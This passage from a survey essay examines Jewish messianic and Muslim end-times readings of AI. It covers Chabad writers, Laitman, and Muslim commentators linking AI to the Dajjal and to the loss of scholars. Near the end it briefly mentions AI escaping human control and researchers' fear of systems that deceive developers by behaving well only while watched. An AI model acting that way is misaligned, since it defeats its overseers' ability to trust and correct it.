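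| Dorsch | Rosh Hashanah 2025 | The child of a king | Loss of distinctiveness |
| Forester | Yom Kippur 2025 | Golem of Prague, Adam as golem | Loss of control briefly, then loss of distinctiveness |
| Springer | Essays for autumn 2026 | Israelites in the desert | Uncertainty and unspecified harm |

Rosh Hashanah fell on 12 and 13 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's post. No text of a sermon on AI from either day has been found, but that doesn't mean rabbis were silent on the subject. Many write their holiday sermons weeks ahead, and traditional congregations don't make recordings on the Sabbath, which fell on 12 September.

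Other holiday messages from those weeks focused on the individual conscience. On 6 September, just before the post, the Israeli rabbi Yuval Sherlo suggested studying AI's faults, such as pretence and eagerness to please, as a way to see one's own. Kadish (2026), the president of Touro University, wrote in *What AI algorithms can't do for you* on 17 September that people must do their own self-reflection. The next day the Jewish broadcaster JBS posted *The Word That Brought the Golem to Life*, a Yom Kippur message by its chief executive, Pines (2026), who took the word on the golem's forehead as a call for more truth in people's lives.

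By November Hollander was complaining that the Jewish classes and sermons he knew of were mostly about what humans can do that machines cannot. He wanted Jews to ask what they could do to make the technology safe. Two weeks later JBS posted *A Tale of Two Towers*, a sermon in which the New York rabbi Hirsch (2026) warned that technology is outpacing people's moral capacity. Hirsch holds that science is neutral and that dignity, responsibility and love must guide its use. Mosbacher had preached a similar view three years earlier, when he compared AI to a hammer or a match.

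## Jewish readings of AI as part of the messianic age

Some Jewish writers see AI as preparation for the messianic age rather than a threat to human survival. Most belong to Chabad-Lubavitch, the Hasidic movement that runs Chabad.org, and they expect AI to spread knowledge and free people from work. All their texts with known dates predate Coxon's resignation, and only a few mention extinction.

### From Isaiah to automation

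The argument starts with Isaiah's promise that knowledge of God will fill the earth as water covers the sea. Maimonides ended his law code, the Mishneh Torah, with that verse. He described, just before it, a world without famine, war, envy or competition, where delicacies are as common as dust and people's only occupation is to know God. He also wrote that the sages longed for this age so they would be free to study, not so they could rule or feast.

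*Rambam's Blueprint*, an essay on a website about the Messiah ("Rambam" is Maimonides' Hebrew acronym), suggests that machines could do the work in the messianic age while people are busy knowing God. It draws on a teaching of Menachem Mendel Schneerson, the Lubavitcher Rebbe, who led Chabad until he died in 1994. The Rebbe said that "others" would meet people's physical needs. The essay argues that AI would make goods abundant while putting so many people out of work that few could buy anything, and that companies might then have to give their products away. It calls this "prophecy fulfilled via simple economics", but this is the weakest step in the argument, since a company without paying customers is more likely to stop producing.

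*AI, Unemployment and Mashiach*, an essay by an Orthodox writer in Jewish Vues, suggests that automation could provide the free time for study expected in the messianic age, and that a universal basic income, which Andrew Yang proposed when he ran for US president in 2020, could support people while they study. The essayist draws on the Talmudic sage Shmuel, whom Maimonides quotes with approval. Shmuel held that the messianic age will differ from the present only in freeing Israel from foreign rule, so the free time has to come about naturally. "The world will learn in kollel", the essayist writes. A kollel is an institution where married men study Talmud full time on a stipend. Jonathan Muskat, an Orthodox rabbi who blogs for The Times of Israel, similarly asks whether automation might be one of the first steps of the messianic era.

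The Jewish Vues essayist doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks AI may create more jobs than it destroys if it remains a tool, and that people will have the leisure to study only if it becomes "an independent actor". People who warn of extinction also fear an AI system that acts independently. The essayist considers how such a system would affect employment, but not whether anyone could stop it.

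The messianic promise could support a stronger argument against extinction than God's promise to Noah does. If the messianic age Maimonides describes is certain to come, humanity can't die out for good before then, because someone must be alive to know God. None of these writers makes the argument in this form. It would also offer limited comfort, because it allows for any number of deaths before that age begins. Maimonides also expected the resurrection of the dead, so God could still keep the promise even if everyone had died.

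### The Zohar's flood of wisdom

Chabad writers add a date from the Zohar, the central work of Kabbalah, or Jewish mysticism. Genesis says that the wellsprings of the deep and the windows of heaven burst open in the six hundredth year of Noah's life. *Where Is Technology Taking Us*, a Chabad.org article, explains that the Zohar applies this to the six hundredth year of the sixth millennium, which was 1840. Gates of wisdom would then open above and wellsprings of wisdom below, and the world would prepare for the seventh millennium as people prepare on Friday for the Sabbath. Chabad takes the wisdom above to be Hasidic teaching and the wisdom below to be science and technology.

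The prediction fits the history of invention only loosely. The article itself concedes that the "rain" of inventions began at least a century before 1840, and the Zohar passage is about wisdom, not machines. The seventh millennium of the Hebrew calendar begins in 2240, so the passage is of little use for predicting the next ten years. It is also based on a verse about the flood that killed almost everyone on earth, which the Zohar reinterprets as a flood of knowledge.

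The Rebbe drew a practical lesson from such texts. Lightstone (2023), in *Chabad*, writes that the Rebbe considered holy uses to be the reason technology exists. He compared it to gold, which, according to a midrash, the world did not deserve and God created for the Tabernacle and the Temple. His followers therefore broadcast his teaching by radio in the 1950s and by satellite in 1980, and were early users of the internet.

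But a purpose doesn't guarantee an outcome. In Exodus, the Israelites use their gold to make a calf before they build the Tabernacle. The Rebbe's examples are all media that carry a human message, so they are a good precedent for a chatbot that teaches Torah but a poor one for a system that acts on its own. According to Chabad NJ's *The Rebbe and the Arrival of the Moshiach*, he taught that observant Jews have nothing to fear from scientific progress. He died long before the extinction warnings, so using that remark to answer them would be his followers' decision. Lightstone wants technology companies to put sacred purpose ahead of profit where necessary, which would be a large change for companies racing each other.

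### A "Messianic End Game"

The late rabbi Yehuda Schwartz responded to the extinction warning more directly than the other messianic writers. His column in The Jewish Press, *Geopolitical Tension and A.I.* (Schwartz, 2023), appeared on 8 June 2023, nine days after the one-sentence extinction statement. It opens by naming great-power rivalry and AI as threats to "our world's very existence". Schwartz had asked ChatGPT about AI, and the first danger it listed was a superintelligence beyond human control, "posing an existential threat to humanity". So he knew the warning, although he quotes it from ChatGPT rather than from the researchers who had just signed it.

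He never asks whether the warning is true. In his view, people without faith see no future and expect Armageddon, while "Torah people" expect the Messiah and a rebuilt Temple, and their faith is a "soothing antidote". After quoting Maimonides and Isaiah, he concludes that the ultimate reason for AI's arrival is a world full of the knowledge of God, and that people should embrace AI and use it wisely. He places these developments at the beginning of the "Messianic End Game".

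Schwartz ends with the Talmud's question of what a person should do to be spared the birth pangs of the Messiah, the troubles that come before the messianic age. His answer is Torah, commandments and good deeds. He acknowledges that Jews have to do these things anyway, but says they should do more of them than ever before. He cites Sanhedrin 98a for the question, but it appears on 98b, where Rabbi Elazar recommends Torah and acts of kindness.

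This is advice for people who can't prevent the troubles and hope to survive them. Schwartz's hope makes the warning irrelevant without refuting it, because a reader who follows him will study more and has no reason to ask whether a laboratory can switch off its own system. He could have drawn a more practical conclusion from the same advice, since the commandments include a duty to remove hazards.

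Yochanan Gordon, a columnist for the Five Towns Jewish Times, comes closer to denying the danger. In *Industrial Revolution 2.0*, written in the summer of 2025, he compares the fear that AI will destroy civilisation with recent warnings that an attack on Iran's nuclear programme could start a third world war, and judges such panic "often exaggerated". He then calls AI a taste of the world to come, because it frees people to serve God. He bases his doubt on a single false alarm over Iran rather than on prophecy, so a reader could share his messianic hope and still reject his estimate of the risk.

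### Simon Jacobson's "AI & Moshiach"

The rabbi Simon Jacobson has done more than most to pass on the Rebbe's teaching. From 1979 he led a team that memorised the Rebbe's Sabbath and holiday talks, when Jewish law forbids writing and recording, and wrote them down afterwards. He gave a workshop called "AI & Moshiach: The Final Frontier" at Chabad's international conference, apparently in November 2025, in front of some of the more than 6,000 people attending. (Moshiach is the Messiah.) One of the movement's emissaries, the rabbis and their wives who run its centres around the world, summarised it in *Will AI Replace Us?*

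By this account, Jacobson cited the Zohar and the Rebbe's view that the surge of knowledge prepares humanity for redemption. He said technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that people must use it responsibly and within limits. He then demonstrated an AI model trained on his own lectures and asked what would become of rabbis, doctors and lawyers if a machine could do their work better. He answered that AI can replicate information but not a soul. The summary doesn't mention extinction.

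Jacobson knows about the warnings. A notice for another of his lectures, The Meaningful Life Center's *AI and the Future of the Human Race*, quotes Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking on the possible end of the human race, then turns to the question of what a human being is. It concludes, "If you see yourself as a soul nothing can replace you". This doesn't answer the warnings, because a machine could kill people without replacing their souls.

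Jacobson was less reassuring at Yale on 18 February 2025, in a discussion that Gutnick Academy's *AI and Jewish Mysticism* (2026) transcribes. He called himself "a real optimist" and said he had no doubt that the soul would prevail and that AI would drive people to a spiritual revolution. But if they don't rise to it, he added, "we will become obsolete". When a student asked whether humanity was risking too much, he replied that the technology was already out. He doubted that anyone could legislate it and wasn't sure he wanted anyone to control its direction. He advised people to "own your soul" through daily study, prayer and good deeds, saying that the machines will take over if people don't take control of their own lives.

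Here hope does call for preparation, but only of the individual. The people who could slow AI down work in a few companies, and nineteen months later the heads of those companies were themselves talking about a slowdown. Another student that evening, who had worked on AI in the army, said the technical problem of alignment was really about not losing control of AI. The philosopher Samuel Loncar, Jacobson's fellow panellist, agreed that nobody can control an agent more intelligent than themselves, but Jacobson did not join that exchange.

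### The 2026 Moshiach and Science Conference

The 35th annual Moshiach and Science Conference met at Chabad's headquarters in Brooklyn on the night of 29 April 2026. Its founder, Shimon Silman, is a mathematics professor at Touro University who runs an institute named after the Rebbe's brother. He proposed the first conference in 1991. The Rebbe approved its continuation in 1993, so his approval applies to a project on science and redemption, not to any claim about modern AI.

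In *Tonight*, Shaul Nemtzov invited people to the conference by writing about AI. He is a designer who feared for his job, and he suggested that workers like him were perhaps being "redirected" rather than replaced. The conference's theme was "The Limitation of Logic". One speaker was to explain where even the most advanced systems reach their limits, and Silman was to show that the technological revolution is part of the redemption. However, limits on what logic can prove also apply to people, and they don't prevent a machine from doing damage.

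The rest of Nemtzov's report on the evening, *The World Is Starting to Give Away Its Secret*, does not mention AI. By his account, Silman argued that the scientific discoveries since 1840 reveal a unity in nature and so prepare people to recognise the unity of God. Silman also contrasted the either-or logic of exile with a messianic logic in which opposites can both be true. His example was a midrash about two boats, one heading north and the other south, that will someday both have the wind behind them. AI seems to have been mainly a reason to attend. Nemtzov wanted to relieve the fear of losing one's place in the world, and extinction did not come up.

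### Laitman's collapse before redemption

Michael Laitman, who founded the Kabbalah association Bnei Baruch, gave a darker version about a year and a half before the 2023 pause letter. In Israel365 News' *Fmr Google executive warns* (2021), he responded to a question about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who had said that AI developers were "creating God". Laitman replied that, according to Kabbalah, people will use technology to its full potential before the redemption and try to make something like a human being. When technology built for their benefit turns against them in war, he said, they will see that all this development has led to "an even greater collapse". He compared the builders of AI to the builders of Babel, who wanted to take God's place.

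Laitman, a Kabbalah teacher, treats the catastrophe as part of the plan. His 2018 essay, Israel365 News' *BIN Exclusive*, promised a rescue if people overcame their egoism. It responded to *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones. He expected such weapons, "and even worse", but saw some good in the prospect because it might frighten people into unity. He quoted a midrash in which the builders of Babel, no longer able to understand one another, fight until half the world is dead. That disaster leaves survivors who can learn from it, as his theory requires, whereas extinction would leave no one to learn.

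Unlike Schwartz and the conference organisers, Laitman asks people to heed the AI researchers' warnings. But his remedy is a widespread change of heart, and a single careless laboratory could cause a disaster before most people have changed.

### Cautions and objections

Some in Chabad are sceptical about AI's messianic role. COLlive's *Is AI a Development of the Geulah* ("redemption") describes a podcast, apparently from June 2023, in which the rabbi Sholom Zirkind argues that AI can speed up the gathering of knowledge but can't by itself fulfil Isaiah's promise. He says that knowing God requires a connection only humans can have, and that the prophets reserve superhuman discernment for the Messiah. This argument limits AI's part in the redemption but is not about its dangers.

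In *Is AI the New Tower of Babel?* (2024), Tzvi Freeman mocks people who are dazzled by chatbots: "So messianic. Let's build it to the sky!" He still wants readers to adopt a "Moshiach mindset", which treats the world as worth the investment, and he hopes that language models can restore the common tongue lost at Babel. He also warns against building only for fame, for money or to beat the competition, a fair description of the race that Coxon later condemned. Freeman combines hope with concern better than anyone else here, but his concern is that builders without a purpose will treat people as interchangeable. He compares a language model to a chart, which leaves out the possibility of losing control of it.

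Two newspaper essays object to the messianic language of the technology industry. One, in J. Weekly, says "We're not waiting for a machine to save us" and describes redemption as slow work, one good deed at a time. The other, in The Jerusalem Post, recalls the Talmud's picture of the Messiah sitting among the poor and binding his wounds one by one. Both essays are aimed at people who expect technology to redeem the world, not at rabbis who find AI in the Zohar, but the objection applies to anyone who treats faster machines as progress towards redemption.

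### Which communities hold this reading

The messianic reading is common in Chabad and appears occasionally elsewhere. Chabad can spread it widely because Chabad.org has nearly 60 million visitors a year, by Lightstone's figures. Some of the Rebbe's followers believe he is the Messiah, but the reading does not depend on that belief. ChabadInfo's *Moshiach & Science on Mount Scopus*, a report on an earlier conference, gives the Rebbe the initials MHM, for "King Messiah", while Freeman's essay expresses a similar hope without making that claim.

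Outside Chabad, the examples come from individual Orthodox writers such as Muskat and the Jewish Vues essayist, who mostly raise the idea as a question or a possibility. A class at a Sephardic centre in Toronto in July 2025, listed by Mayim Achronim, covered the role AI might play in the final redemption and the chances of a global blackout. No comparable text has turned up from a Conservative or Reform rabbi, or from a leading authority on halakha. Some Hasidic leaders outside Chabad have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about AI. The Satmar Rebbe gave his emergency address against it four weeks after the Brooklyn conference.

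## Muslim readings of AI as a sign of the Hour

Muslim writers who connect AI with the end of the world mostly see it as one of the troubles that precede the Hour, whereas Chabad's writers see it as part of the preparation for an age of peace. The Muslim writers usually link AI to the Dajjal, the great deceiver, because it can fake voices, faces and whole events. Some instead link it to a minor sign, the disappearance of religious scholars. These Muslim writers mainly fear that people will lose their faith, and few discuss extinction. None says that AI could bring about the Hour.

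Arabic headlines can make the Dajjal reading look more common than it is, because Arabic uses one phrase, *al-masih al-dajjal*, for both the Muslim deceiver and the Christian Antichrist. The news site Arabi21 used the phrase in *Why do many think AI is al-masih al-dajjal?* on 25 September 2026, but the article summarises a BBC report about Christian pastors who find AI in the Book of Revelation. It also quotes the scholar Noreen Herzfeld, who thinks talk of the end grows when change is fast and sudden because it helps people make sense of the strain. Her explanation would also fit the Muslim texts, since most of those with a known date are from 2025 and 2026.

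### Malik on superintelligence and the Dajjal

Mansoor Malik connects superintelligence with the Dajjal more directly than anyone else. His guest column, *Süper yapay zekâ, deccâl fitnesi ve Meryem oğlu İsa Mesih’in dönüşü* ("Super AI, the trial of the Dajjal and the return of Jesus the Messiah, son of Mary"; Malik, 2026), appeared on the Turkish news site Haber7 on 29 August 2026, about ten days before Jacob Coxon's resignation. He begins by saying that he studied at the University of London and at the Abu'n-Nur Islamic college in Damascus, holds traditional licences to teach, and has spent many years researching the signs of the end, but he mentions no religious office.

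He then tells readers that the column is a reflection that "may be right or wrong" and that only God knows for certain. He tells them not to take it as a fatwa, a ruling that scholars agree on, or a claim to know the unseen. He has particular reason to be careful, because the column later criticises people who gather religious information online and speak as authorities without proper training.

Malik's argument starts from the speed of AI, which can finish in hours research that used to take months. He regards the technology as a benefit that God provides through human intelligence, and holds that its value depends on how people use it. He worries that people mistake plentiful information for knowledge. He cites a hadith from Bukhari's collection, the one Sunnis trust most. In the hadith, God removes knowledge through the deaths of scholars rather than by taking it from people's hearts.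 People then choose ignorant leaders, who answer religious questions without knowledge and lead everyone astray.

Malik then discusses superintelligence, noting that Geoffrey Hinton and other leading experts have drawn attention to the risks of very advanced AI. He writes that his own research has led him to consider a possible relationship between such systems and the Dajjal's trial. He offers this as an idea to think about, not as a definite interpretation of the hadith.

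Hinton supports only part of this argument. AP News' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) compared him to "a modern-day prophet" and noted that he began to warn the public in 2023, after he left Google. Malik cites him as an expert on the power of the technology, and Hinton is a good source for that. But Hinton also signed the one-sentence extinction statement, and he fears machines that nobody can control. According to Beattie's *Dajjal* (2022), Muslims usually picture the Dajjal as "a malevolent creature in human form". Such a figure could use a superintelligence only if it obeyed him, and if Hinton is right about control, it would not.

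Five weeks later Malik (2026) drew a looser connection in *Yapay Zekâ, Teknolojinin Hızlı Yükselişi ve Manevî Uyanış* ("AI, the rapid rise of technology and spiritual awakening"). He asks in the subtitle whether the Dajjal is at the door, but says plainly in the column that AI is not the Dajjal, and thinks it wrong to identify every new technology with the Dajjal. He describes AI as a human invention that can do great good in medicine and education, but becomes dangerous when people use it to deceive, exploit and control others. He sees the Prophet's warnings as chiefly a call for believers to protect their faith and their ability to recognise the truth.

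Malik bases his practical advice on two verses of the Qur'an. One forbids knowingly mixing truth with falsehood (2:42), and the other requires people to check news before acting on it (49:6). He therefore advises everyone, not only journalists, to verify a picture, voice or video before sharing it. He also reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that powerful AI must not develop outside human control and that power must not be concentrated in a few hands. The rule about checking news helps with neither problem, because recognizing fake videos does not make people better able to stop a system that its makers no longer control.

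### Jordão on one man with an AI assistant

João Silva Jordão's essay *The Dajjal Will Need Artificial Intelligence* is entirely about the concentration of power. Jordão, a Portuguese convert to Islam and political activist, has a doctorate in urbanism and claims no religious training. He wrote the essay for the Islamic Human Rights Commission, a campaign group in London, in mid-2025 or later, since it discusses the US military's decision that summer to commission executives from four technology companies as officers. The idea had appeared earlier in Kaleem Hussain's *Digital Dajjal*, a December 2023 blog post that Jordão lists in his bibliography.

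Jordão calls his essay speculative. He takes reports of events that Muslims have traditionally understood as miracles and suggests how a man with a capable AI assistant and other technology could fake each event.

In a hadith from Muslim's collection, the Dajjal commands the sky to rain on people who accept him, and those who reject him suffer drought and famine. Jordão suggests that weather weapons could do this, with AI calculating where a country is most vulnerable. He cites rumours about HAARP, an American research station that studies the upper atmosphere, and an accusation by Iran's former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad that the United States was causing droughts in Iran. He admits nobody has fully verified these claims. AI would add little, because no machine can make rain on command.

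Bukhari reports that the Dajjal will camp near Medina and the city will shake three times, after which every unbeliever and hypocrite will go out to him. Jordão imagines a tyrant who uses AI to analyse the ground and sets off earthquakes at exactly the right moment, so that the public takes them for divine anger. This fits the hadith badly, because in another version in the same collection the Dajjal cannot enter Medina and God drives the unbelievers out, so the earthquake would not be the Dajjal's trick.

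In a report from Ibn Majah's collection, the Dajjal asks a Bedouin whether he would accept him as his Lord if he raised the Bedouin's dead parents. Two devils then take the parents' form, call the Bedouin their son and tell him to follow the Dajjal. Jordão suggests this could be done with glasses that recognise a stranger's face, search social media for his parents and project moving, talking images of them. Companies already use AI to copy the voices of dead celebrities. This is Jordão's best match between AI and the hadith, because the parents are fake in both, though readers who take the hadith literally will question the need to replace the devils with software.

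Jordão writes that the Dajjal will have a "floating nail" in front of one eye, which he takes to be a small wearable screen, a more advanced version of Google Glass. The wording in the hadith he quotes as evidence is "a floating grape". Another hadith mentions a thick film over the Dajjal's eye, and the Arabic for it resembles the word for a fingernail, which may explain the mistake. Even so, the film covers a blind eye, so it doesn't support his reading of the nail as a screen.

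His larger claim doesn't depend on these details. He thinks AI will be more dangerous as an assistant to a small group or one man than as a machine that acts on its own. He quotes the novelist Ray Bradbury, who said he was not afraid of robots but of "the men who play with toys". Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar and one of the most senior figures in Sunni Islam, has expressed a similar concern without mentioning the Dajjal. The Egyptian paper Akhbar el-Yom (2026) reported on 28 June that he had warned of a collapse of values and of a few people controlling humanity's future if AI develops without moral limits.

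Jordão writes that the extinction warnings are not "completely false" and that AI could act on its own against the interests of the human species. But, like Marcus, he suspects the companies of using the warnings as marketing. He also thinks they let people blame machines for what a group of humans has done. This second criticism is more useful than the first, and it resembles Gil Student's rule that no company may excuse itself by pointing to the algorithm. The essay's long opening, on Freemasons who supposedly direct Western governments, is a further reason to be wary of his political judgement.

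In Jordão's scenario, human extinction would defeat the Dajjal's purpose, because he wants people to worship him. He might still starve whole countries that refused him, as the hadith about drought suggests.

### Rashid's "age of deception"

Fawzia Rashid, a Bahraini novelist and columnist with no religious office, discusses extinction more directly than Malik or Jordão. Her column *The Age of Deception: From the Rational Human to the Dominant Robot* appeared in the Bahraini daily Akhbar al-Khaleej on 6 October 2026, four weeks after Coxon's post. She mentions employees who quit AI work once they understood the danger, and refers to her earlier columns on "serious possibilities" that AI would annihilate humanity. The title puns on the Dajjal's name, which shares a root with *dajal*, the Arabic word for deception.

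Rashid begins with the creation of Adam, whom God honoured above other creatures, giving him a mind and free will and making the angels bow to him. In her account, Satan refused to bow and has exploited human weaknesses ever since. She supports technology that serves people, but she considers the attempt to build a machine that surpasses the human mind evil, and controlled by the Dajjal or by people who promote deception in the name of progress. She says Satan's worshippers among the developers want to challenge God by making something superior to his most honoured creature, and to take over the human mind and will so that Satan can declare victory.

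She offers no evidence that Satan's worshippers build AI, and her own column contains a simpler explanation, which is competition. She writes that the developers' warnings count for nothing because AI keeps advancing and companies and great powers keep competing. Coxon explained the race in much the same way without alleging a conspiracy. The difference matters in practice because governments can restrain competitors with rules that apply to all of them, but rules would do little to restrain people who wanted to defy God.

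The second motive is also hard to reconcile with annihilation. Satan can't control the will of dead people, and Rashid herself writes that he will go on tricking human beings until the Day of Resurrection, which implies that humanity will survive until then. She doesn't connect this with the danger of extinction. She says only that everything, including the developers' plans, is in God's hand alone, even if the developers believe they are in control. That could mean that God will stop them, or that he will let them succeed for reasons of his own.

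### AI and the loss of scholars

Omar Suleiman, the American imam who founded the Yaqeen Institute, has much more religious standing than these three writers and a large following online. His lecture of 30 June 2026, *The Rise of the Unqualified* (Suleiman, 2026), is the ninth episode of his series *Signs of the Hour* and discusses the same hadith about the death of scholars that Malik cites. He calls the death of scholars the most consequential of the minor signs and also the quietest, because an earthquake makes the news but few people notice when a scholar dies. The Yaqeen Institute's Canadian site gives the episode a more alarming title, *When AI Replaces Your Imams*, although AI takes up only a few minutes of more than an hour.

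Suleiman says that his listeners have probably seen the last generation of scholars who learned without depending on AI. In his view, AI can replace an imam who still stands in the mosque, because the imam can have it write the whole khutbah from a prompt. If the congregation knows too little to notice, it will reward people who prompt and perform well. Information will then be everywhere while the people who can interpret it disappear, which is how he understands the hadith. Another report says that "the pen" will spread before the Hour, and he takes this to mean writing in general, including typing on a keyboard.

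He also describes how errors could enter religious teaching. A printer leaves a vowel mark out of a book of hadith, an error a trained scholar would silently correct. Someone digitises the faulty page, others copy it, and developers feed it to a language model that repeats the error to millions. This is the firmest of the links between AI and the signs, because people can check whether it happens without believing in prophecy. But Suleiman himself says the early printing of religious books already caused such errors. AI therefore speeds up an old problem, and because the sign fits several centuries, it can't show that the Hour is near.

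Suleiman contrasts AI with Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century jurist of Medina, who answered four of a visitor's forty questions and said "I don't know" to the rest. Suleiman says AI will never say that, because companies build it to give customers what they want. He exaggerates, since some models decline questions, but many still guess when they lack the information.

The lecture comes closest to discussing mass death when Suleiman cites a hadith that knowledge will be lifted, ignorance will descend and killing will increase. He reads it as a sequence in which people lose guidance, then morality, and then kill one another, either because they misread texts or out of plain ignorance. In this sequence, AI contributes to the loss of guidance, and humans do the killing. He doesn't mention machines escaping human control, and he promises to say more about AI the following week.

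Haya Ahmad, a medical student and Sunday school teacher in the US state of Georgia, connects the loss of scholarship with the Dajjal. In MuslimMatters' *AI And The Dajjal Consciousness* (2025), she describes an AI-altered clip of Abdur Rahman al-Sudais, a leading imam at the Grand Mosque in Mecca, that kept confusing people after the Saudi authorities exposed it as false. She quotes a hadith about a time when holding on to religion will be like grasping a hot coal. She says the Dajjal will take only the form that the texts describe, but argues that relying on AI makes people easier for him to deceive when he comes. An undated Friday admonition on the Russian site Islam-Today likewise raises the question of whether AI is already preparing people's minds for the Dajjal.

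| Writer | Report | Feature of AI | Inference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik | The Dajjal's trial in general | Superintelligence | It may have a part in the trial | Low, by his own account |
| Jordão | Rain, earthquake, dead parents, the eye | Planning, prediction and faked people | AI lets one man fake miracles | Speculative about the means, certain that the Dajjal will come |
| Rashid | The Dajjal, with no particular hadith | Machines that surpass the mind | The Dajjal or Satan's followers direct AI | High, without evidence |
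| Suleiman | Death of scholars, spread of the pen | Chatbots that answer religious questions | AI hastens the loss of knowledge | High about the sign, moderate about AI's part |
| MuslimMatters | Religion like a hot coal | Fake clips and chatbot advice | People become easier to deceive | Moderate |

No Malay or Twelver Shi'i text that treats AI as a sign of the Hour has turned up.

### The objection that the signs are miracles

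Some Muslims object that the signs are acts of God and need no technical explanation. *Technology, End-Time Signs, and the Demands of Faith*, an unsigned article on the website Tohed, attacks writers who use AI and robots to explain the Dajjal's mount, the man he brings back to life and the Beast that will come out of the earth and speak. The article argues that fitting the signs into a scientific framework sets a limit on God's power. It reasons that God brought a she-camel out of a mountain for the prophet Salih, so he can bring a speaking creature out of the ground. It adds that earlier Muslims accepted that the moon split at the Prophet's gesture, though they had no science to explain it.

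The objection works against writers who think the signs must have a technical explanation. It is weaker against someone like Jordão, because most of the feats he explains are the Dajjal's. Muslims already regard the Dajjal as a fraud, so saying that he uses tricks does not limit God. The objection applies better to technical explanations of the Beast, which the Qur'an says God himself will bring out of the earth.

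A named scholar, Khizr Hayat, is more cautious. His fatwa *The Relationship Between Dajjal and Modern Technology*, also on Tohed and apparently translated from Urdu, answers a reader who asked whether the Dajjal would use AI. Hayat replies that the Dajjal's extraordinary powers are a matter of faith, but that only God knows whether they will be supernatural or work through physical means. He says technology is useful as a comparison but does not define what the Dajjal is. If ordinary people can do astonishing things with it, he reasons, the Dajjal can plausibly do more.

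Hayat adds his own argument that the Dajjal's powers must exceed the technology of his time, since the hadith say that he will deceive great numbers of people. If he could do only what people already do with aircraft, AI, video editing and virtual reality, Hayat reasons, there would be nothing special about him and nobody would believe his claims. This argument keeps some force even though fake videos fool people every day, including people who know that such videos exist, because believing that a clip is real is a much smaller mistake than believing that the man who made it is God.

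Hayat's fatwa isn't binding, and he isn't widely known outside his own circle. Better-known scholars make related objections without directing them at AI. In the same lecture, Suleiman warns against preachers who attract an audience with novel interpretations, including new ideas about the Dajjal and the Day of Judgement. He tells listeners to stay with the majority of scholars. He doesn't name anyone, but his warning would cover Jordão's wearable-screen interpretation. Similarly, one reader of Ahmad's article commented that Muslims should learn about the Dajjal from people of knowledge and not extrapolate from AI.

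Akram Nadwi, an Indian-born hadith scholar who teaches in Britain, dislikes such speculation. In *The Descent of ʿĪsā ibn Maryam (ʿalayhimā al-salām)*, a dialogue about the return of Jesus, he at first refuses to answer, saying that these inquiries bring no benefit in religion or worldly life and lead only to fruitless argument. By that standard, a Muslim could drop the question of whether the Dajjal will use AI and still take the extinction warnings seriously, because whether a machine might kill people matters to worldly life.

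On 10 September 2026, the newspaper Youm7 (2026) reported that Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, had ruled that Muslims may not use AI to create visual scenes of the Day of Resurrection. The ruling concerns pictures of the unseen and does not settle whether AI is a sign of the Hour.

### Whether prophecy requires survivors

The hadith about the end could support an argument against extinction, since the Dajjal needs people to deceive. Other reports strengthen the argument. The reference publisher EBSCO says the Mahdi will rule a worldwide kingdom for seven to nine years, and an article on Islam-Today recounts that Jesus will rule with justice after his descent. Both reigns require living subjects. The same article retells a hadith that the gate of repentance has been open since God created people and will close when the sun rises in the west, which implies that people will still be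 alive then.

Read literally, other well-known hadith imply that some people will still be alive when the Hour begins, so AI cannot kill everyone before then. In one, two men have spread out a cloth between them when the Hour arrives, and they have no time to complete the sale or fold it up. Another says that the Hour will come only upon the worst of people. Nor could extinction by AI be the Hour itself, because the Qur'an describes the Hour as a time when the sun goes dark and the mountains move, which a machine could not cause.

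None of these writers draws that conclusion, although several mention beliefs that could support it. Malik names the return of Jesus in the title of his August column, and Rashid writes that Satan will be at work among humans until the Resurrection. They may not have seen the need to draw it, since they use the Dajjal to warn people about deception. They may also have hesitated to offer what could sound like a guarantee. The guarantee would be weak anyway, because it sets no minimum number of survivors.

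The argument also depends on taking the events as literal and still to come. An article in Monthly Renaissance treats the return of Jesus as "a symbolic phenomenon" and cites Javed Ahmad Ghamidi, a Pakistani scholar known for questioning the physical descent. Ahmadis, whom most other Muslims do not accept as Muslims, believe that the promised Messiah has already come, in the person of their founder, Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, who died in 1908. On this view, the Messiah's coming can't guarantee that anyone will be alive in the future. Rehmatullah, who chairs an Ahmadi team in the United States, welcomes AI as a meeting of many branches of knowledge and sees faith and technology converging on one divine truth.

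Twelver Shi'a have the strongest version of the argument. They believe that the earth is never without an Imam, and that the twelfth Imam has been alive and in hiding since the ninth century. If so, at least one human must survive until he appears, and he will need followers when he does. No Shi'i author has been found who applies this argument to AI.

The unsigned article on Tohed suggests that a large-scale disaster will come before the signs. It says that modern technology will not last forever, and that people have used it to make weapons "capable of destroying the world entirely". This refers to nuclear war, not AI. But a believer can evidently insist that the signs are miracles and still think that humans have the means to destroy the world. Both beliefs can be true only if God prevents the destruction or enough people survive it for the Dajjal to deceive.

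### Action or waiting

These writers recommend things a believer can do alone or with a teacher, rather than passively waiting for the end. Malik wants people to verify what they share. Suleiman tells them to attend weekly classes, support their local imams and, if they are young, take a year off to study. Ahmad recommends patience and sound knowledge, and the Russian admonition recommends the Qur'an's eighteenth chapter, which hadith describe as a protection against the Dajjal. These are reasonable defences against deception, but they do not protect against an AI system that kills people without persuading them of anything.

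The Muslim writers covered here use the Dajjal almost entirely to warn the public about fake videos and bad religious advice. The theme of deception also applies to AI laboratories, since AI researchers fear systems that deceive their developers. A Muslim writer could take the Dajjal as a warning to those developers not to trust a machine just because it behaves well while they are watching.

Jordão's reading leads most easily to fatalism. He believes that the prophecies about the Dajjal will "inevitably" come true, and his title says that the Dajjal will need AI. If both claims are right, no law or campaign can stop someone from building that AI. Yet Jordão also quotes Bradbury's advice to take the toys away from the men who play with them, without explaining how that could succeed. Hayat's answer avoids this difficulty, because if nobody knows whether the Dajjal will use technology, Muslims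 can support a ban on superintelligence without trying to obstruct a prophecy.

According to a hadith in Ahmad ibn Hanbal's collection, someone holding a palm seedling when the Hour arrives should plant it if he can. This is a stronger instruction against waiting, though none of these writers quotes it.

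## Muslim warnings based on pride, stewardship and self-destruction

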